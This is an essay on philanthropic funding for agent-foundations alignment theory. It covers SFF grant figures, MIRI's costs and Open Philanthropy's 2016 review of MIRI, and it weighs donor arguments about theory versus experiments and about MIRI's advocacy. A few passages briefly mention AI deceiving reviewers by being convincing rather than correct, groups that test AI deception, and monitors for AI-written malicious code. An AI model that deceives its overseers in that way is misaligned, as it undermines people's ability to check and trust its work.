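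MIRI's tax filings give a single total for all salaries, so they allow only a rough estimate of what its agent-foundations team cost. The team's size is unknown. Scott Garrabrant cost about $207,000 in 2023, and at that rate three people would have cost about $620,000 a year and five a little over $1 million. The average cost per person was probably lower, since Garrabrant was among the best-paid staff, but these figures leave out travel, office space and payroll taxes.

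The table adds that estimate to the corrected series, in millions of dollars. The 2024 estimate includes half a year's salaries and no severance pay.

| Year | Narrow set | MIRI's team (estimate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.40 | 0.62–1.03 | 1.02–1.43 |
| 2023 | 1.05 | 0.62–1.03 | 1.67–2.09 |
| 2024 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.52 | 0.67–0.88 |
| 2025 | 2.12 | | 2.12 |
| 2026 | 2.25 | | 2.25 |

The total for 2026 is only 8% to 35% above the total for 2023. New money fell by almost 60% in 2024, because SFF recommended little for theorists in the year that MIRI stopped employing them.

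Eisenstat, a former MIRI research fellow, is the clearest case of other funding replacing MIRI's. SFF recommended $1,196,000 for his programme from 2024 to 2026, a quarter of the narrow set's corrected total for those years. The series probably omits whatever replaced the salaries of Garrabrant and Abram Demski, as well as MIRI's continued support for Kosoy.

### Pledges and dates

Matching Pledges made up only $92,000 of the narrow set's total in 2025 and $159,000 in 2026. If recipients claimed none of them, the totals would be about $2.03 million and $2.09 million, and the increase in 2026 would fall from 6% to 3%.

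The wider set depends much more on pledges, which account for $1.31 million of its 2025 total, mostly through PIBBSS, and $1.38 million of its 2026 total. Without them, the totals would be $2.32 million and $3.56 million. The true figures lie between these and the ones in the table.

The years in the series are those in which SFF made its recommendations, and recipients often spend the money later. Orthogonal's 2023 money was probably enough to last through 2024, so the low point would have been less severe for it than for someone who had just lost a job at MIRI. Most of the 2026 money will pay for work in 2027. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of these delays. The average is about $1.1 million to $1.5 million a year for 2022 to 2024, including MIRI's team, and $2.2 million a year for 2025 and 2026.

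### Money from outside SFF

Other funders have supported the same groups, but few have published the amounts. The table lists the grants with known recipients.

| Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Funds | ALTER | over $150,000 in several grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Dovetail | $60,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Kosoy; Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal | not public |
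| FTX Future Fund | ALTER | $320,000, of which it kept about $107,000 |
| ARIA | Dovetail | at most £500,000 |
| ARIA | Kosoy and ALTER | not public |
| Manifund donors | PIBBSS | $25,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | PIBBSS | $1,925,290 in 2023 and 2025 |

Known outside grants to the narrow set add up to about $317,000, compared with nearly $6.2 million from SFF and Lightspeed over the five years. That comparison exaggerates SFF's importance, because CORAL alone had to find at least $260,000 of a year's spending from other sources, nearly as much as all the known outside grants. If other groups depend as much on unpublished money, the true total is far higher than the series shows.

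ARIA funding is probably the largest missing item. If Dovetail received the full £500,000 from ARIA, that grant was worth about two thirds of what SFF recommended for Dovetail in 2026. Manifund has contributed little so far.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own grant programme, the Alignment Project. The figures given here do not include any money these groups have received from it.

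Some of the outside money also comes from Tallinn. SFF recommended $692,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023 and $90,000 for Manifund in 2024. If either passed some of that on to a theorist, adding its grants to SFF's would count the same dollars twice. The overlap also means that theorists have fewer independent sources of support than they have funders.

In the summer of 2026, theorists gained another place to apply for funding, Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons. It uses the S-Process to distribute money from any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year, and it expected its first round to total about $20 million. According to Mowshowitz, individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor, whereas SFF's main rounds require them to have one. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. Applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due around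 23 October, so the 2026 figures include none of its grants.

Mowshowitz was an evaluator in the first round, and he expects many new donors once people at Anthropic and OpenAI can sell their shares on the stock market. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects the new wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger's estimate covers giving to all causes and depends on both companies going public.

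### Compared with empirical alignment research

SFF's recommendations for theory have grown relative to those for experimental work. Four of the best-known groups that experiment on existing models are METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help; FAR AI, which studies AI systems' weaknesses; Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy; and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive people. The table compares SFF's recommendations, in thousands of dollars, for these four groups and the corrected narrow set.

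| Year | Narrow set | Four empirical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | 1,798 |
| 2023 | 1,053 | 8,543 |
| 2024 | 363 | 838 |
| 2025 | 2,120 | 1,467 |
| 2026 | 2,250 | 3,391 |

The 2023 figure includes $3,247,000 for the testing team that became METR. The narrow set received 16% as much as the four groups from 2022 to 2024, and 90% as much in 2025 and 2026. One reason is that SFF's recommendations for the four groups dropped sharply after 2023. For example, SFF recommended more than $1 million for Redwood in both 2022 and 2023 and has recommended nothing for it since.

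The theorists' share of SFF's money for AI is still modest. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that $29.4 million of the 2025 round went to organisations working on AI, and the grants recommended for the narrow set come to 6.7% of that. The post sorts organisations based on a brief look at their websites and gives a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million, which changes the share by less than half a percentage point either way.

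Outside SFF the difference is much larger, because empirical groups have bigger funders. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund has had more than $10 million for safety research and independent tests of advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is more than SFF and Lightspeed together approved for the narrow set from 2022 to 2026.

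Redwood's income shows the difference best. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is almost six times the $6.2 million that the narrow set was due from SFF and Lightspeed over five years, and nearly three times the wider set's $12.8 million. The grant probably covers more than one year. If it covers three, Redwood gets $12 million a year from a single funder, over five times what SFF recommended for all seven narrow-set recipients in 2026.

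## What are the arguments for and against funding these groups?

Coefficient Giving has made no grant to agent-foundations theorists comparable to what it gave Redwood. It explained its doubts about this kind of work in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy and was deciding how much to give MIRI.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with how a theorem-proving program can reason reliably about programs like itself. MIRI had written up four of the five, and four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided these up, with two advisers to each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme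 officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers compared the five results with what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. That comparison is harsh because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though the five results were not its whole output. The theorem-proving paper was better received, and its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. An unfinished paper by Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads CORAL, received very mixed reviews.

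The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). In MIRI's own 2023 poll, the median forecast for AGI was 2032. So by 2023, many of MIRI's researchers expected roughly the future in which the advisers had thought the theory would be least useful.

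MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. That is a reasonable warning in a field few outsiders are qualified to judge, but it also makes a bad review hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy looked for a better test and did not find one. The review was also incomplete, because MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, logical induction, which it thought was its most impressive. MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed that result, after a presentation.

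Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The largest sum would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000, partly because of what the grant's size would signal to others. MIRI (2016) still welcomed the grant as its largest so far and hoped to double its research team again.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others were. MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them. It also saw value in having some researchers look for ways that standard approaches could go wrong. It was unsure of its own verdict because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most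 optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times as much. It attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research. When it added to the grant in 2019, it saw the pros and cons much as before and based the amount on a committee's combined judgements. It was therefore paying for a large share of MIRI's budget without having been convinced by the research.

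### Should donors pay for theory?

Experiments usually show sooner than theory whether an idea works. To test whether a monitoring system can catch an AI writing malicious code, a researcher can plant some and count how much the system finds. A theorist's definition of a goal may look right for years before someone notices a case that it handles badly. Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research works best when researchers stay close to the latest machine learning, and it worried in 2016 that only one recent hire at MIRI had much experience with it.

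Supporters of theory reply that experiments on today's models may be misleading about much stronger ones. Suppose a developer trains an AI by rewarding answers that human reviewers approve of. As long as the reviewers can spot mistakes, the AI does best by being right. Once its answers are too complicated to check, it may do just as well by being convincing, and years of good results with weaker models would not have revealed the problem. Theorists hope to find principles that hold at any level of ability, but like Kosoy's and Dovetail's theorems, those principles will help only if their assumptions hold for real systems.

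Zvi Mowshowitz has a different argument for theory. He was on SFF's Freedom Track in 2024, when it was the only track to fund agent foundations. In his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that AGI will probably come from large language models but that humanity's chances would be better with a design that people could understand and direct. He sees agent foundations as one way to get there. He also thinks decision theory and game theory could help people make better choices during the development of advanced AI, even if nobody finds a new design.

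Mowshowitz does not expect this to work in the typical case. He worries that theorists will publish papers that nobody reads or acts on, and he admits that other work has become more urgent. He still supports the field because few people work in it and real progress would be very valuable. The table gives his view of the groups that he lists under mathematics and agent foundations and that also appear in the field's funding totals. His confidence rating is how sure he is that a group is at least a good choice, so even "low" is a recommendation.

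| Group | Further money it could use | Confidence | His comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | $250,000 to $2 million | High | Worth continuing, even if progress has been slower than hoped |
| Eisenstat Research | $250,000 to $2 million | High | Two researchers, funded for now but with limited runway |
| Orthogonal | $250,000 to $2 million | High | A long shot; his sources are less enthusiastic than they were |
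| Topos Institute | over $2 million | High | Probably amounts to nothing, but with a large upside and little risk |
| AFFINE Algorithm Design | under $250,000 | Medium | Solid work by Johannes Mayer, who could hire help |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | under $250,000 | Low | Looks "rather bonkers", but people he trusts endorse it strongly |

The guide lists Orthogonal as a group that could use more money in late 2025, which is some evidence that it was still active then. But Mowshowitz combined findings from two years and warned that some of his information could be out of date.

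The field could absorb little money. Excluding Topos, the five groups could use at most $6.5 million between them, less than a fifth of Redwood's $36 million grant. A few donors could therefore pay for most of the field, which strengthens the case for funding theory. The case is limited, however, because money alone will not produce many more theorists, as Kosoy recognised when she tried to hire one.

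Mowshowitz says he had no time to seriously investigate every promising SFF application, and he wished he had time to study CORAL's questions properly. He relied partly on people's earlier work and on the opinions of people he trusts. The review that found MIRI's theory unimpressive was much more thorough, but it is ten years old and covered five results, none of them by the newer groups. Neither his assessment nor the review is a good basis for confidence about Dovetail or Eisenstat today.

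Funding theory also now takes money from other good projects, whereas a grant to a theorist in 2021 may have displaced very little. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications as a Recommender in 2021, but he had more good ones than he could support in 2024, and still more in 2025. *The Big Nonprofits Post*, the guide he wrote after the 2024 round, already had a section on agent foundations.

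He advises donors to favor a good project more if it is hard to explain to large funders, as long as the donors understand it themselves. Projects that are easy to explain probably have money already, so other funders may have examined and rejected the ones still looking for it. In 2024 he gave direct machine-learning research a lower priority, partly because others could see its value. This argument works for donors who know a theorist's work well, but for everyone else, a project that is hard to explain may just be weak.

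Mowshowitz would also like more donors to give unconditional grants to people they trust. He thinks applying for money takes up researchers' time and pushes them towards work that is easy to justify. He has received such gifts and says they are why he can write full-time. Independent theorists, who often reapply every year, would gain a great deal from them. However, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 that a graduate student would be much more productive with a supervisor. If that holds for theorists in general, isolated researchers need more than steady money.

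These disagreements depend on how likely a rare success is. Suppose, using invented figures, that $2 million spent on theory has one chance in 1,000 of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that the same money spent on experiments has one chance in ten of cutting it by 0.1 points. Each then buys an expected reduction of 0.01 points. If the chance for theory is instead one in 10,000, experiments buy ten times the expected reduction. A funder would struggle to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 by reading the theorists' papers.

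### Is MIRI's advocacy a good use of donations?

Mowshowitz gives MIRI his highest confidence rating but tells donors to support it "if and only if this aligns with your model and preferences". He thought its book was at least a modest success, and he wants MIRI to be able to pursue whatever strategy it thinks best, even where he disagrees. He saw the closing of its agent-foundations team as a bad sign for the world and an honest reflection of what MIRI believes.

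Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasons for giving, agrees more directly with MIRI's aim. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) favours a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He thinks nobody knows how to write milder rules that would prevent extinction, though he supports such rules in case he is wrong. He also considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

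Dickens does not think a ban will happen. He calls it "a bad plan", but less bad than any other he has heard. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, well below MIRI's estimate, and admits he has no strong argument for preferring a pause. His view rests mostly on his low opinion of the alternatives. Someone who expects alignment research to succeed could agree with him about the politics of a ban and still fund researchers instead.

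He prefers MIRI's policy research to that of other groups because it starts with what would prevent extinction and works back to the steps governments would have to take first. He thinks many policy groups choose subjects that are easy to publish on. He also trusts MIRI because he ranked it among his top choices in 2015 and 2024, which he takes as a sign that he will still like it in future. This is evidence more about his own judgement than about MIRI's results. The book's launch is better evidence of those results, since it went better than he had expected a year earlier.

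Other groups also call for a halt. Dickens considered PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress and had received most of his donations the year before. He found good evidence that nationwide protests work, but no evidence he trusted about small ones. Among the groups that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, he found only ControlAI advocating a pause. MIRI has the best-known book on the subject and a team working on how governments could enforce a halt, so a donor who wants to fund either has few other choices. A donor who mainly wants more people to write to Congress may do better to fund another group.

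Some critics think MIRI's messages do harm. In 2016, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem and afraid of being associated with it. When MIRI announced its turn to advocacy in January 2024, one commenter predicted that it would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. Others welcomed the change but wanted Yudkowsky to sound more like MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, whom they found more measured in interviews.

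The little evidence about MIRI's messages is more favourable. In a comment on the same announcement, someone from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tests how articles about AI change readers' opinions, reported that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article had scored fairly well. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke have endorsed MIRI's book, so some eminent people are now willing to be associated with it. However, endorsements do not show that readers changed their minds, and an article that scores well with ordinary readers could still annoy the researchers Open Philanthropy had in mind. Comparing application numbers at alignment training programmes before and after 2023 would help test the claim that MIRI discourages researchers.

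Other critics doubt the argument itself. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* points out that Yudkowsky developed his case when he expected programmers to build AI by hand, and that he reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which learn from data. She thinks the difference could matter because today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 appeal argued that if MIRI's leaders had not shown that they understood deep learning, donors should not move millions of dollars to them from the world's poorest people or from other AI safety groups.

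Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that the choice of technology was never central to Yudkowsky's argument. He said that any system powerful enough to end wars or invent cures for ageing would be very hard to make safe, and that developers understand neural networks less well than hand-built programs. He also thought that MIRI's old warnings about AI systems deceiving people and pursuing the wrong goals were coming true. Another commenter accepted that powerful AI would be hard to make safe but thought the book's claim that everyone would die went far beyond that. The commenter suggested that an AI might make a deal with people or have no aims of its own. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims and warned against trusting scenarios just because they are easy to imagine.

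Even a partial rebuttal of MIRI's arguments can weaken the case for a donation, because a halt would be expensive to enforce and governments would have to think the danger very large before agreeing to one. Dickens believes a halt makes sense even if the risk is much lower than MIRI estimates, but he thinks nobody has yet made that case well.

### What donors can find out about MIRI

MIRI's two most recent requests for money drew complaints about missing information. A reader of its late 2024 status update commented that it hardly mentioned what MIRI had done that year and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was short on detail and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal. Much of the year had gone into hiring, training and projects not yet announced.

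When the appeal came a year later, a donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The donor wrote that keeping dangerous research private might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The donor suggested that MIRI could at least publish the hours spent on secret projects, the general type of work and whether it was still going on.

Sabien answered that secrecy was a lesser reason than MIRI's wish to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in advance. He thought that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less, and that MIRI was mostly asking other donors for money. The donor pointed out that other organisations change their plans often and still explain which projects worked and what they cost.

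Sabien then called the agent-foundations team and the book clear successes, and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, although it failed. He also said that people at MIRI are fairly accurate when they estimate a project's chance of success, but donors can't check that without seeing the estimates. MIRI spent about $14.5 million in total in 2020 and 2021, and its accounts don't show how much of that went to the failed push.

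Donors can use MIRI's tax filings and budget to see roughly what kind of work a gift will support, but not what earlier projects achieved for the money spent. Large donors can ask MIRI about this privately. Two of them gave most of the money MIRI has raised recently, so MIRI has little financial reason to write the detailed reports that small donors want.

Smaller groups can be more open than MIRI. Alex Altair's report on his first Dovetail fellowship has the kind of detail that MIRI's critics asked for. But Tamsin Leake planned to limit who saw Orthogonal's findings, for the same reason as MIRI.

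### What evidence could settle

Better records would answer some of the questions about cost. Altair's fellows produced six posts for about $24,000, or $4,000 a post, not counting Altair's own time. Figures like these could show whether one group is wasteful compared with another, provided they cover the same expenses, but not whether the posts were any good.

Use by other researchers is a better measure of quality. Sabien says that many of the agent-foundations team's ideas have become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Someone could test this by counting how many empirical researchers cite *Embedded Agency* or logical induction, and how many of them use the ideas in their own experiments. Low numbers would count against theory meant to help with present systems, but less against Kosoy's work, which aims at a proof she has not finished.

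Career paths are also easy to record but harder to interpret. PIBBSS points to former fellows at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of them would have gone there anyway, and comparing fellows with applicants whom PIBBSS narrowly rejected would give a rough idea of how many. Donors would still disagree about what counts as success. Dickens thinks a large minority of people in AI safety make things worse, and a donor who shares MIRI's wish to stop companies from building superintelligence may not be glad to see a former fellow join one of those companies.

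Whether to fund these groups also depends on how hard alignment is and how much time remains. If today's methods, with some improvement, will work on much stronger systems, experiments deserve most of the money. If alignment needs new theory and researchers have decades, a few million dollars a year for theorists looks cheap. If it needs new theory and powerful AI is less than ten years away, theorists will probably finish too late unless governments slow AI companies down. In that case, MIRI's advocacy would help the theorists more than another grant.
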